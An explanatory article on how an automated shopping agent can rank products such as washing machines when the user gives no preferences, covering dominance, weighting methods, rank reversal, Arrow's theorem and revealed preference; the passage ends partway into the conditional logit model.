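# How an automated agent can pick the "best" option when the user has not stated their preferences

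## What an agent is asked to do when told to find the best

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as searching websites, filling in forms, and paying if someone has given it a payment method. Shopping agents do this for purchases. The user, the person the agent is choosing for, types an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent should return a product or a booking.

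The instruction can be as short as "buy me the best washing machine". An agent can look up prices and stock from shops, and test results from laboratories. It can't look up how much better a machine has to be to justify a higher price, whether the user would pay extra for lower emissions, or how much a breakdown would bother them. The agent needs these preferences, or assumptions about them, to choose the best machine, because the cheapest one is rarely also the most reliable and the least polluting.

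### Four washing machines

Decision analysts, who study choices of this kind mathematically, use the word attribute for a respect in which options differ and which someone may care about. Suppose an invented shop sells four washing machines, and the agent has found four attributes for each:

| Machine | Price (euros) | Test score (higher is better) | CO2 (kg a year) | Chance of failure within five years |
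|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 60 | 90 | 20% |
| B | 550 | 80 | 80 | 10% |
| C | 800 | 85 | 40 | 8% |
| D | 600 | 75 | 85 | 12% |

The agent can rule out D if it knows the direction of each of the user's preferences (cheaper is better, fewer breakdowns are better), even if it doesn't know how strong they are. B costs 50 euros less than D, scores 5 points higher, emits 5 kg less CO2 a year and fails less often. D is therefore a dominated option, meaning another option matches or beats it on every attribute and beats it on at least one.

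Dominance depends, however, on which attributes are compared. If D were 45 cm wide and B 60 cm, and the user had a 50 cm gap beside the sink, D would be a candidate again. Dominance also depends on the accuracy of the figures. A difference of two percentage points in failure rates could easily be noise, and if D turned out to be more reliable, B would no longer dominate it.

Once D is ruled out, the choice among the other three depends on what the buyer values, even if buyers agree on every figure in the table. A is the cheapest, and C is the best on everything except price. B is not the best on any measure, but neither A nor C dominates it. B costs 200 euros more than A, scores 20 points higher in tests, causes 10 kg less CO2 a year and is half as likely to fail. C costs another 250 euros and scores only 5 points higher than B, with a slightly lower chance of failure, but it halves the emissions.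 A student who moves out in a year has good reason to take A. A family that runs the machine every day may find B worth the extra 200 euros, and C would suit someone who has the money and is trying to cut their emissions.

More facts help a little. If a repair costs 150 euros, ten percentage points of failure risk come to 15 euros in expected repair bills, which the agent can add to the price. But a breakdown also means a week without clean clothes, and no test laboratory can report how much a particular user minds that.

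The buyers differ in their trade-off rates, meaning how much of one attribute each would give up for one unit of another. A buyer who considered only price and test score would prefer B to A if a point were worth more than 10 euros to them, since B costs 200 euros more and scores 20 points higher. Analysts often record the same information as weights, which express how much a move from the worst to the best level of one attribute matters compared with the same move on the others. Among A, B and C, the price runs from 800 euros down to 350 and the test score from 60 up to 85, so price has the larger weight if saving 450 euros matters more to the user than gaining 25 points. Asking a user whether they care more about price or quality therefore gets no definite answer until someone specifies how much of each.

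### Three ways a preference can be missing

Some users who give no weights do have them and just didn't type them. A user may know that 600 euros is the limit and that reliability comes first, but leave this out to save time. Such a preference is unstated, and the agent could learn it by asking one question.

Other preferences are unknown to the user who has them. Someone may say, and believe, that they always buy the cheapest option, but for ten years have bought the sturdier, more expensive model of every appliance. Their purchases follow a consistent preference, but asking them about it produces the wrong answer. Their order history is probably a better guide, although some of the appliances may have been gifts or the only ones in stock.

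A user may also have no existing preference for the agent to uncover, even with a good question. Many people have never considered what 40 kg of CO2 a year is worth to them in euros. If asked, they will work out an answer on the spot, and may well give a different one if the wording changes. Or they may think hard about B and C and end up with incomplete preferences, meaning they neither rank one machine above the other nor consider the two equally good.

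A person making a single purchase can have an unstated price limit, an unrecognised taste for sturdy machines, and no view on emissions. The agent can't tell these apart because none of them is in the request, but they need different remedies. If the agent mistakes a missing preference for an unstated one, it will ask, get an answer, and store a reaction to one question as a lasting fact about the user.

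### A list and a purchase

Search engines also receive this request without stated preferences, but that usually causes little trouble because the user makes the choice. Someone who searches for "best washing machine" sees A, B and C with their prices and picks one. The order of the results has some influence, but the user makes the trade-off and doesn't have to put it into words. Seeing the options can also help users form preferences they don't yet have, such as whether a washing machine is worth 800 euros to them.

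An agent that has to buy must order one machine, and its choice implies a judgement about weights even if nobody wrote one down. If it orders A, it has treated B's advantages over A as worth less than 200 euros. An agent's default weights are the ones it in effect applies when the user has stated none, and every rule for choosing implies some. Taking the machine with the highest test score leads to C, while taking the one with the most test points per euro leads to A. Both rules give emissions and breakdowns a weight of zero, even though they look neutral.

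In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) describe how shopping systems once returned a ranked list, but users now increasingly give them a payment method and a standing instruction such as "buy the best match and don't ping me unless you have to". This change makes mistakes harder to undo. A user who dislikes the top search result can scroll down, but one who dislikes a product the system has bought must send it back, if the shop takes returns.

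### How far people delegate purchases

People's willingness to hand over a purchase depends heavily on how much of the choice goes with it. Oteh, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Talk to my AI agent*, surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries for the consulting firm Accenture, online, between 7 and 22 January 2026. They separated three levels of delegation:

| What the agent may do | Share willing |
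|---|---|
| Carry out set tasks strictly on instruction, such as reordering, renewing a subscription or pursuing a complaint | 74% |
| Choose the best available option within limits such as a budget, with the user checking before payment | 32% |
| Start and complete purchases by itself within such limits | 9% |

The 74% figure is the one that gets quoted, and it is easy to confuse with a second 74% in the report, which is the share who would rather rely on a personal AI agent than on their best friend if someone else had to buy a thing for them. Neither figure is very informative about buying a washing machine. A request to find the best one belongs in the second row if the user looks at the choice before paying, and in the third if they don't. It fits either row only loosely, because the survey's wording assumed that the user had set a budget and given some preferences. The sample request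 for the middle level was for a family holiday in May under 2,000 dollars, which is much more specific than a request for "the best holiday".

Acceptance of fully autonomous buying also varied somewhat by type of purchase. It was 12.5% for insurance, telecoms and utilities, and between 7% and just over 8% for travel and for a group that includes beauty, fashion and electronics. One interviewee in Hong Kong would happily leave detergent, rice and even plane tickets to an agent, but wanted to choose the hotel room and airline seat personally because of details like the view and the feel of the room, which an agent would have trouble even listing as attributes.

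The survey also found that 63% of respondents wanted agents to shop for their "idealized self", for instance by steering them towards healthier food or keeping them on budget. This makes the agent's job harder, because copying these users' past purchases would repeat the habits they hoped to drop.

These are statements of intention, collected by a firm that advises retailers on selling through agents, when few respondents can have used one. Later figures on behaviour show the same pattern more strongly. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle transactions. According to the US National Retail Federation, 59% of American shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black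 Friday shopping*). Yet autonomous agents accounted for less than 1% of transactions over those days, according to *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026), and the payments company Adyen put their share of what it processed below 0.5% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). At Stripe, another payments company, agents placed orders worth 20 million dollars (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). Stripe had handled 40 billion dollars over the same shopping days a year earlier, so if that total held steady, the agents' share was about 0.05%.

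Reluctance is only part of the explanation. *美国AI代理购物迎来“黑五”大考* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the firm Human Forward tested 200 websites and found that about half of the large retailers and popular brands do not let an AI assistant complete a purchase. As a sign of faster growth, the article also reports that Meta's assistant Muse passed 10 million users about six weeks after its launch in the United States and Canada. Roughly a quarter of them shop through it, and their orders average about 200 dollars, which suggests they buy more than staples such as paper towels.

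For now, most people who shop with AI use it to compare options and then decide for themselves. McKinsey's *An update on European consumer sentiment* shows the same pattern in Europe, where about four in ten of those who consulted generative AI on a purchase used it to compare options and fewer than a quarter used it for steps such as checkout or repurchase. Few choices are therefore fully delegated, but the problem of missing weights remains. A chatbot that recommends a single machine has made the same trade-off as an agent that buys it, and a user in a hurry may well not look at the alternatives.

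### From the request to one machine

An agent told to order "the best washing machine" has to find the attributes that matter, estimate how much weight the user gives each one, use those weights to rank A, B and C, and then decide whether to ask the user a question or place the order.

Agents often fail to identify which attributes matter. When Visa sent 22 agents shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, and Wahba mentions agents that did not know to ask whether a television had to work with a games console. For a washing machine, the hidden attribute might be noise or the width of the gap beside the sink. Some attributes are hard limits, because a machine that does not fit is useless at any price. Others, like the chance of failure, do not appear on any label, so the agent has to estimate them from repair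 surveys or reviews.

The weights are harder to estimate because the user holds the evidence for them. An agent may have the user's earlier orders or a passing remark about money, but sometimes it knows only what other customers chose. Such evidence rarely supports a single number, so an honest estimate would be a range, for example that this user would pay between 5 and 30 euros for an extra test point.

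To combine attributes and weights, the agent needs a value function, a rule that gives each option one number, with higher numbers for more preferred options. The agent's ignorance about the user does no harm if B ranks first across the whole range of plausible weights, but it does harm if the winner changes from A to B somewhere within that range. For a user who looks only at price and test score, with a plausible range of 5 to 30 euros a point, A and B change places at 10 euros a point.

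Before acting, the agent may need to ask the user about trade-offs or for permission to buy. Asking how the user weighs price against emissions ("would you pay 250 euros more to halve the emissions?") can change which machine the agent picks. Asking for confirmation ("shall I order B for 550 euros?") determines whether the agent may go ahead. Shimizu and colleagues argue that even an excellent match is not enough to decide this. In their account, whether the agent should decline to buy, confirm first or buy automatically depends on how well the product information answers the user's concerns, whether the purchase is reversible, how the price compares with what the user normally accepts, and whether time is short.

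In one study, fifteen annotators acted as shoppers with given profiles, in clothing and hotel booking, and marked the furthest step they would let an agent take unprompted. In the most favourable case, the item suited the shopper, the information was complete, the price was normal, and the shopper could still undo the purchase. Even then, only 26 of the 63 judgements were for letting the agent buy, while 33 were for confirming first and 4 were for not buying at all. The exact split means little because the panel was small and the purchases were invented. But the annotators had profiles showing what the shopper cared about, and an agent told only to find the "best" option has much less information.

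## Turning several attributes into one ranking

Decision analysts usually rank options by scoring each one on every attribute, multiplying each score by a weight, and adding up the results. For an option x with levels x₁ to xₙ on n attributes, the formula is

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here v₁ converts a level of the first attribute, such as a price of 550 euros, into a score between 0 and 1. That attribute's weight is w₁, and all the weights add up to 1. The weighted sum of the scores is called the additive value function. Bouyssou, Tsoukias and colleagues trace it to work by Debreu in economics (1960) and by Luce and Tukey in psychology (1964), which Raiffa and Edwards then brought into decision analysis.

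### When adding up is legitimate

Any value function, additive or not, assumes that the user can compare every pair of options and that their preferences are transitive: if they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C. For a finite list of options, these two conditions also guarantee that some value function exists, as Bouyssou and Pirlot explain in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (MCDM is multiple-criteria decision making).

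Adding up scores for each attribute also requires that the trade-offs a user makes among some attributes not depend on the levels of the others. Decision analysts call this mutual preferential independence. For example, a user who would pay 100 euros for ten more test points on a machine that emits 90 kg of CO2 a year must also be willing to pay 100 euros for them on a machine that emits 40 kg. If at least three attributes matter to the user and some technical assumptions such as continuity hold, independence guarantees that some additive function reproduces the user's ranking. This result is Debreu's theorem, which Keeney and Raiffa made a standard tool of decision analysis in 1976. With only two attributes, the guarantee requires a further condition.

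Preferences that break the rule are easy to find. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a meal with two attributes, main course and wine. Most gourmets want red wine with beef and white with fish, so no single score for red wine can be right for both meals. They also consider someone who likes variety and wants steak tomorrow after pizza today, but pizza tomorrow after steak today. An agent that planned this person's dinners for a week by adding up a separate score for each evening would choose their favourite dish every night.

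Many decision analysts reply that such failures come from a poor choice of attributes. The agent could add "variety" or "wine suits the dish" to the list, then add up the scores as before. Similarly, a washing machine's low chance of failure is worth less if the warranty includes a loan machine, so failure and warranty are not independent, but the agent could replace both with the expected number of days without a working machine. However, someone has to notice the problem, and an agent that takes its attributes from a shop's filter menu probably won't.

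Scoring each attribute separately adds a subtler assumption. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Smith, 2022), Smith asks whether mutual preferential independence is enough for an additive function. Dyer agrees that it is, but adds a caveat about value functions that analysts define separately for each attribute. A user who puts 575 euros "halfway" between 350 and 800 is comparing the sizes of two improvements, whereas the independence condition concerns only which of two options they would choose.

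### Three users and three winners

To apply the formula to the washing machines, the agent can put the four attributes on a common scale. For each attribute, it gives the worst level among A, B and C a score of 0, the best a score of 1, and any level in between a proportional score. Prices run from 350 to 800 euros, so B, at 550 euros, gets a price score of (800 − 550)/(800 − 350), or 0.56. "Quality" here is the test score.

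| Machine | Price | Quality | Emissions | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The straight line is a simplification, since the first 100 euros saved may matter more to a user than the last. *Supporting multiattribute decisions in scenario planning using a simple method* (Goodwin, 2019) cites a rule of thumb from Edwards and Barron that straight lines are good enough if a step at one end of the scale is worth no more than twice the same step at the other end. Scaling failure risk like any other figure is also a simplification, because some people mind risk out of proportion to its size.

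Three invented users, Thrifty, Even and Practical, weigh the four attributes differently. Thrifty cares mostly about price, Even gives all four the same weight, and Practical wants a cheap, good, reliable machine and doesn't care about emissions.

| User | Weights (price, quality, emissions, failure) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | **0.70** | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Even | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | **0.75** |
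| Practical | 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0.3 | 0.40 | **0.71** | 0.60 |

Each machine wins once, and only the weights differ between the users.

The weights are easier to judge in euros. Thrifty gives the price range of 450 euros seven times the weight of the quality range of 25 points, which values 25 points at about 64 euros, or 2.60 euros a point. Practical's weights value a point at 13.50 euros and Even's at 18 euros. Even's weights treat 450 euros, 25 test points, 50 kg of CO2 a year and 12 percentage points of failure risk as equally important. These amounts are only the gaps between the machines that this shop happens to sell, so the weights are less neutral than they may look.

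### Why a weight needs a range

Practical's weight of 0.4 for price applies to prices that span 450 euros. If the prices ran only from 540 to 550 euros, almost nobody would want price to count for 40% of the decision.

Swing weighting sets each attribute's weight by asking how much the user values a swing from its worst level to its best. The analyst describes an imaginary machine with the worst level of everything: 800 euros, 60 test points, 90 kg of CO2 a year and a 20% chance of failure. The user chooses one attribute to improve to its best level, and that swing gets 100 points. The user then picks the next swing and rates it against the first, and so on for the remaining attributes. Practical might give 100 points to the price swing, 75 each to quality and failure, and 0 to emissions. Dividing each score by the total of 250 gives the weights in the table.

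The more natural question, "how important is price to you?", leaves out the range of prices, and people's answers hardly respond to it. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments in which direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range. Swing weights and weights derived from trade-off questions did respond, but less than the theory requires. Von Nitzsch and Weber, in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found too little adjustment with both methods they tested.

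*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects these results using an index that is 1 when people adjust their weights fully to an attribute's range and 0 when they don't adjust at all. Von Nitzsch and Weber's participants averaged 0.34. In Fischer's data the index was 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions. Beattie and Baron found no adjustment in five of six experiments. The exception used made-up scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants could not connect to anything they knew.

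That exception suggests that people have a general sense of how much price or quality matters, based on the ranges they know from experience, and rely on the options in front of them only when they lack that experience. If so, a user who tells an agent "price is the most important thing for me" is probably reporting a general attitude. The agent can't use that as a weight for a list where the prices are nearly the same.

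Monat shows how a small price difference can decide a ranking. Three cars cost 15,900, 16,000 and 16,100 dollars, and the buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The most expensive car, an Accord, is the best on everything except price. But if the analyst spreads the 200-dollar difference over the whole scale from 0 to 10, the cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins with 7.0 points to the Accord's 3.0. The Cavalier would still win, by 5.07 to 4.94, if the buyer adjusted the weights for the narrow price range with an index of 0.62, the level Fischer measured for swing weights.

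### How a useless machine changes the winner

The same error can make a ranking depend on options that nobody would buy. Suppose the shop adds machine E, which costs 2,000 euros and is otherwise identical to C. E is dominated, so it should make no difference to anyone. But if the agent rescales the attributes over the new list, prices now run from 350 to 2,000 euros, and B's price score rises from 0.56 to 0.88 and C's from 0 to 0.73. With the same weights as before, Thrifty's scores become:

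| | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without E | **0.70** | 0.57 | 0.30 | – |
| With E | 0.70 | 0.80 | **0.81** | 0.30 |

Thrifty's worst option has become the best one, which analysts call a rank reversal. D, the dominated machine in the original list, would not have caused a rank reversal, because its figures all lie within the ranges that A, B and C already set.

The mistake was to keep the weight at 0.7 when the range it covers grew from 450 to 1,650 euros. Before E was added, Thrifty's weights made 25 test points worth 64 euros. Afterwards, the same weights made them worth 236 euros, and the value of lower emissions and fewer failures rose by the same factor. The total value of C's advantages over A rose from 193 to 707 euros. This exceeded the extra 450 euros that C costs, so the agent switched from A to C even though Thrifty's preferences had not changed.

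The agent can fix this by keeping the trade-off rates constant and recalculating the weights when the range changes. If 25 points are still worth 64 euros to Thrifty, the weight of price has to rise to about 0.90 over the new range, and the other three weights fall to about 0.035 each. The scores are then 0.90 for A, 0.85 for B, 0.76 for C and 0.10 for E, so A wins again. An agent that stores "2.60 euros per test point" for a user can apply it to any list of machines, which it can't do with "price: 0.7". A shop that wanted to sell C could list E just to make agents that rescale without adjusting their weights choose C.

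People make a similar mistake without any formula. In a laboratory experiment, *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. Participants bought more when price increases widened the range of prices, and the average participant was willing to pay about 17% more when the list included a seemingly irrelevant extra option. An agent that copies how people choose from a list could therefore also be swayed by the price range and by seemingly irrelevant options.

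Monat proposes changing the scales instead of the rates. The buyer draws on experience to name an excellent price and a terrible one, and these become the ends of the scale, whatever the shop has in stock. General importance ratings then do less harm, because the scale matches the range people already have in mind. Monat tried this on 42 students and staff, using three cars whose prices differed by less than 1%. The method ranked the Accord first and the Saturn second for every participant. With swing weights and scales fitted to the three cars, the Accord still came first for 98% of participants, but the Cavalier came ahead of the Saturn for 14%.

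Monat counts those 14% as errors, which is debatable. A person could reasonably prefer the Cavalier, which was 100 dollars cheaper but had slightly worse fuel economy and style. Monat also designed the experiments around cases where fitted scales were likely to do badly. Still, the idea suits an agent, which could take typical market prices as the ends of its scale without asking the user anything. The agent should not treat those ends as the user's own view.

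An agent can also compare options using trade-off rates, without calculating weights. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe even swaps, using the example of a consultant choosing among five offices. The consultant says, for example, that a commute five minutes longer would be acceptable if eight percentage points more of the clients lived nearby. The analyst uses this trade-off to adjust one office's commute and client figures so that all the remaining offices have the same commute, which can then be ignored. Further swaps remove services and size from the comparison, and the analyst drops dominated offices along the way until one is left. The consultant only has to judge the trade-offs that matter for this list. But a new office on the market requires new questions, and an agent comparing 200 washing machines would have to ask far too many.

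### Splitting one attribute into several

The way an agent divides up its attributes can also change the weights. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives described by three, four, five or six attributes. Participants gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail, with several weighting methods. One explanation is that people start by sharing the weight equally among the items they see and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* uses this explanation in a model for correcting the weights.

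Later work makes the effect less certain for any one person. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that averages over large groups don't describe individuals and tend towards equal weights anyway. In the experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), dividing an attribute sometimes lowered its weight and sometimes raised it. So an agent can't correct a user's answers by subtracting a standard amount.

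An agent that gives every attribute the same weight will automatically give quality more weight when quality is split into several attributes. If it considers only price and quality, at 0.5 each, B wins with 0.68, and A and C get 0.50. If it then replaces the quality score with separate test results for washing, rinsing and spinning, and each machine scores the same on all three as it did for quality overall, the agent has learned nothing new. But with four attributes at 0.25 each, C now beats B by 0.75 to 0.74. Product pages list a dozen technical features and one price, so an agent that treats every line as an attribute will tend to give price too little weight.

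### Weights when the user has said little

Everything so far assumes that an analyst can question the decision maker at length. Bouyssou contrasts this setting with recommendation systems, where nobody analyses the user's objectives, the attributes and options are whatever is available, and access to the user is limited. A shopping agent is much closer to a recommendation system, so it needs weights that take little effort to obtain, and equal weights take the least.

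The classic case for equal weights is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), which compared methods of predicting an outcome from several measures. In one example, the outcome was how faculty members would later rate graduate students, and the measures were the students' test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of their college. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, while a simple sum with equal weights reached 0.48. Weights fitted statistically to half of the data and tested on the other half reached 0.38. Equal weights did better than human judges in all five such studies.

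Dawes's explanation is that people are good at picking the measures that matter but bad at combining them, and that the exact weights make little difference as long as each has the right sign. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards called this a flat maximum, because weights near the best ones give almost equally good results. Dawes adds that the measures must first be put on comparable scales. Adding euros to kilograms makes no more sense than adding raw test scores to grade averages, which Dawes calls "nonsensical".

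Dawes's result does not apply directly to choosing a washing machine. He was predicting an outcome, and his predictors tended to go together. For example, students with good grades often have good test scores. *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) points out that choices are different, because a sensible chooser drops the dominated options first. Among the remaining options, one that is better on one attribute is usually worse on another, so the weights matter a great deal.

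They cite an unpublished simulation by David Seaver with 1,000 options and five attributes, in which the "true" weights were very unequal. Seaver compared the resulting scores with those from simpler weights:

| Weights used | Correlation with true scores, all 1,000 options | Correlation, 100 non-dominated options |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.752 | 0.514 |
| Unequal, in the right order | 0.970 | 0.959 |

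Stillwell and Edwards also give an example with eight cars, four of which are dominated. For the other four, scores from equal weights have a correlation of 0.90 with the buyer's true scores, but they put the wrong car first. Because the buyer chooses only one car, they lose 17.3% of the value they could have had, despite the high correlation.

Dawes's own example of a real choice fits this account. In the 1970s, policymakers in Denver could not agree on how to weigh three properties of police bullets, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. The bullet they found was better at stopping an attacker than the standard one and less likely to injure people seriously or harm bystanders. Because it dominated the standard bullet on these measures, any positive weights would have favoured the change. The choice among the non-dominated bullets still depended on the weights.

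Seaver's table suggests a compromise in which the agent asks the user only to rank the swings from most to least important, then calculates the weights by formula. The best-known formula gives rank-order centroid weights, which are the average of all the sets of weights that fit the user's order. For n attributes, the attribute ranked k-th gets a weight of (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)/n. With four attributes, the weights are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. The older rank-sum formula gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

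For a user who ranks price first, then failure, quality and emissions, both formulas choose B. The method works less well for Thrifty, who ranks price first and the other three attributes equally. The centroid formula gives price a weight of 0.52 and divides the rest equally, so it chooses B. A would suit Thrifty better, because price matters to Thrifty seven times as much as any other attribute, and a ranking doesn't record that. But the error is fairly small. By Thrifty's own weights, B scores 0.57 and A scores 0.70, while C, which equal weights would have chosen, scores 0.30.

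Researchers disagree about which formula is best. In simulations, *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* found centroid weights more accurate at picking the best option than the other formulas it tested, though all did surprisingly well. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight methods with a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited from real people, and centroid weights did relatively poorly. The sum reciprocal method, which blends rank-sum weights with weights in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, matched the elicited weights most closely. Giving each attribute 0.716 times the weight of the one ranked above it did just as well on three of the four measures.

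The disagreement seems to come from how the simulations generate "true" weights. *A note on using centroid weights in additive multi-criteria decision analysis* shows that the ranking of the formulas depends entirely on this choice. Goodwin explains that centroid weights do well if people divide 100 points among the attributes, while rank-sum weights do well if people give the top attribute 100 and rate the others freely below it. The results with real weights are therefore more trustworthy, though they measure closeness to people's stated weights, not whether people got the right product.

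Goodwin ran 250,000 simulated decisions to test an even simpler method, which uses ranks for the options as well as the attributes. It picked the same option as the full method more often than a centroid-based method did on large problems, and almost as often on small ones. All these shortcuts still need the user to rank the swings, and a request like "buy the best washing machine" doesn't include that ranking.

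Some recent systems have a language model supply the judgements instead. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) has models compare criteria two at a time, derives weights from the answers and checks whether the answers are consistent, which many earlier studies did not do. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) has models play patients, physicians and managers who choose between shorter waits and fewer opening hours. It tests whether their choices stay the same when the options are reordered, and whether they favour an option that is better on both measures. An agent should pass such tests before anyone relies on its weights, though a consistent model's weights can still be very different from the user's.

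### Rules that limit or refuse trade-offs

The additive function is compensatory, meaning that a good score on one attribute can make up for a bad score on another. Sometimes it shouldn't, as when a machine is too wide for the gap beside the sink. *Veto Values in Group Decision Making within MAUT* gives the example of a couple buying a home, one of whom rules out anything under 40 square metres whatever the price or location. An agent can handle such cases by first removing the options that fail a cut-off, then adding up the scores of the rest.

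Cut-offs are less suitable for preferences that are matters of degree. If Practical says "at most 540 euros", the agent rejects B for being ten euros over the limit and buys A, which Practical likes much less. People often state limits because they are easier to give than trade-off rates, so an agent that finds a much better option just over the limit has good reason to mention it.

A lexicographic rule picks the best option on the most important attribute and uses the next attribute only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter. If price comes first, A wins, and it would still win if B cost only one cent more. If any other attribute comes first, C wins. B can't win under any order because it isn't the best on any attribute, even though it is the right machine for Practical.

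The agent could choose B if it treated differences of five test points or less as ties, because B would then tie with C on quality and win on price. But a new machine with 75 points for 400 euros would tie with B on quality and beat it on price, while losing to C by ten points. Since C loses to B, the agent's preferences would be circular, and which machine it bought would depend on which two it compared first.

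Outranking methods compare options in pairs. One option outranks another if it is at least as good on attributes whose combined weight reaches a threshold, say 0.6, and isn't unacceptably worse on any single attribute. With Practical's weights, C outranks B because it is better on quality and failure, whose weights add up to 0.6. The additive function put B first by a clear margin. The results differ because this simple version of outranking counts a lead of 5 test points as a full win, the same as a lead of 20.

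Now suppose Practical vetoes any machine that costs at least 250 euros more than its rival. C can no longer outrank B, but the attributes supporting B don't carry enough weight for B to outrank C, so the method leaves the two unranked. That may accurately reflect a user's incomplete preferences, but an agent with one order to place still needs another rule to choose between them.

### What happens when attributes only rank the options

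Outranking resembles voting, and it can produce the kind of cycle that Condorcet described for voters in 1785. For example, among three hotels, P is the cheapest, followed by Q and then R. Q has the best location, followed by R and then P. R is the quietest, followed by P and then Q. P beats Q on price and quiet, Q beats R on price and location, and R beats P on location and quiet. Whichever hotel the agent books, another one is better on two of the three attributes.

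Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes how philosophers and engineers have put criteria in the place of Arrow's voters. In that form, the theorem concerns rules that start from a ranking of the options on each attribute and produce one overall ranking. With three or more options and at least two attributes, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

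- It works for any combination of rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- If one option is better than another on every attribute, it ranks higher overall.
- The order of two options depends only on how the attributes rank those two.
- No single attribute always gets its way.

Each of the familiar rules violates at least one of these conditions. Preferring the option that wins on more attributes can produce a cycle, as it did with the hotels. A lexicographic rule makes its top attribute a dictator. The Borda count, which gives points for first, second and third place, lets a third option change the order of the other two, as E did with Thrifty's ranking.

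Philosophers dispute whether the theorem applies here. Susan Hurley argued that it doesn't apply to moral criteria, because a criterion, unlike a voter, can rank given options in only one way, so the rule for combining criteria doesn't have to handle every combination of rankings. Samir Okasha used the theorem to question whether scientists can choose rationally between theories by criteria such as simplicity and fit to the data. Michael Morreau gave a reason to think it doesn't apply to that choice, but showed elsewhere that related theorems about a single set of rankings sometimes do. Hurley's argument has some force for a single purchase, but less for an agent that uses the same rule for washing machines and hotels and can't know in advance what rankings it will meet.

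One way out is to use more than rankings. Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to include how strongly each person prefers one option to another, and found that this helps only if the strengths can be compared between people. The same is true of attributes. The agent knows how much the options differ on each attribute, for example that C costs 250 euros more than B and emits 40 kg less CO2 a year, but it needs a trade-off rate to compare those amounts. With a rate for every attribute, the additive function gives a complete ranking that has no circles and isn't dictated by a single attribute. If the rates stay fixed, the order of A and B doesn't depend on E either.

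An agent can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result by using grades, which don't require exact exchange rates between attributes. It grades every option on each attribute, for example as "excellent", "good" or "poor", and ranks the options by their median grade. With an odd number of attributes, this method satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions. But a grade must mean the same thing on every attribute, and Morreau has shown that a closely related impossibility result holds if the graders might have very different standards. An agent that grades A "excellent" on price and C "excellent" on emissions therefore assumes that A's price and C's emissions are equally valuable, and whether they are depends on the user.

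## Inferring preferences from past choices

A shopping agent may have records of the user's past purchases, which can contain evidence of how the user weighs different features when the request doesn't say. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers' preferences through their purchases. If someone buys one thing when they could have afforded another, they reveal that they like the thing they bought at least as much as the other. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

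Even one purchase can narrow down a trade-off rate. Suppose a user who looks only at price and test score chose B over A and C. B cost 10 euros more than A for each extra point, so a point was worth at least 10 euros to them. C offered 5 more points than B for another 250 euros, and they turned it down, so a point was worth at most 50 euros.

A later purchase can narrow this range or contradict it. If the same user declines to pay 80 euros for ten extra points when buying a machine for a holiday flat, a point seems to be worth at most 8 euros, and no single rate fits both purchases. Real order histories often contain such contradictions, so an agent needs a method that allows for some inconsistency.

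### Fitting weights to inconsistent choices

The conditional logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, treats each choice as partly random. Every option has a utility, a weighted sum of its attributes much like the additive value function, and the probability of choosing an option rises with its utility. With price and quality as the only attributes, the utility of option j is

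V(j) = b₁ × price + b₂ × quality

and the probability that the person chooses it from a list of n options is

P(j) = exp(V(j)) / [exp(V(1)) + … + exp(V(n))]

The exponential function, exp, turns every utility into a positive number, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

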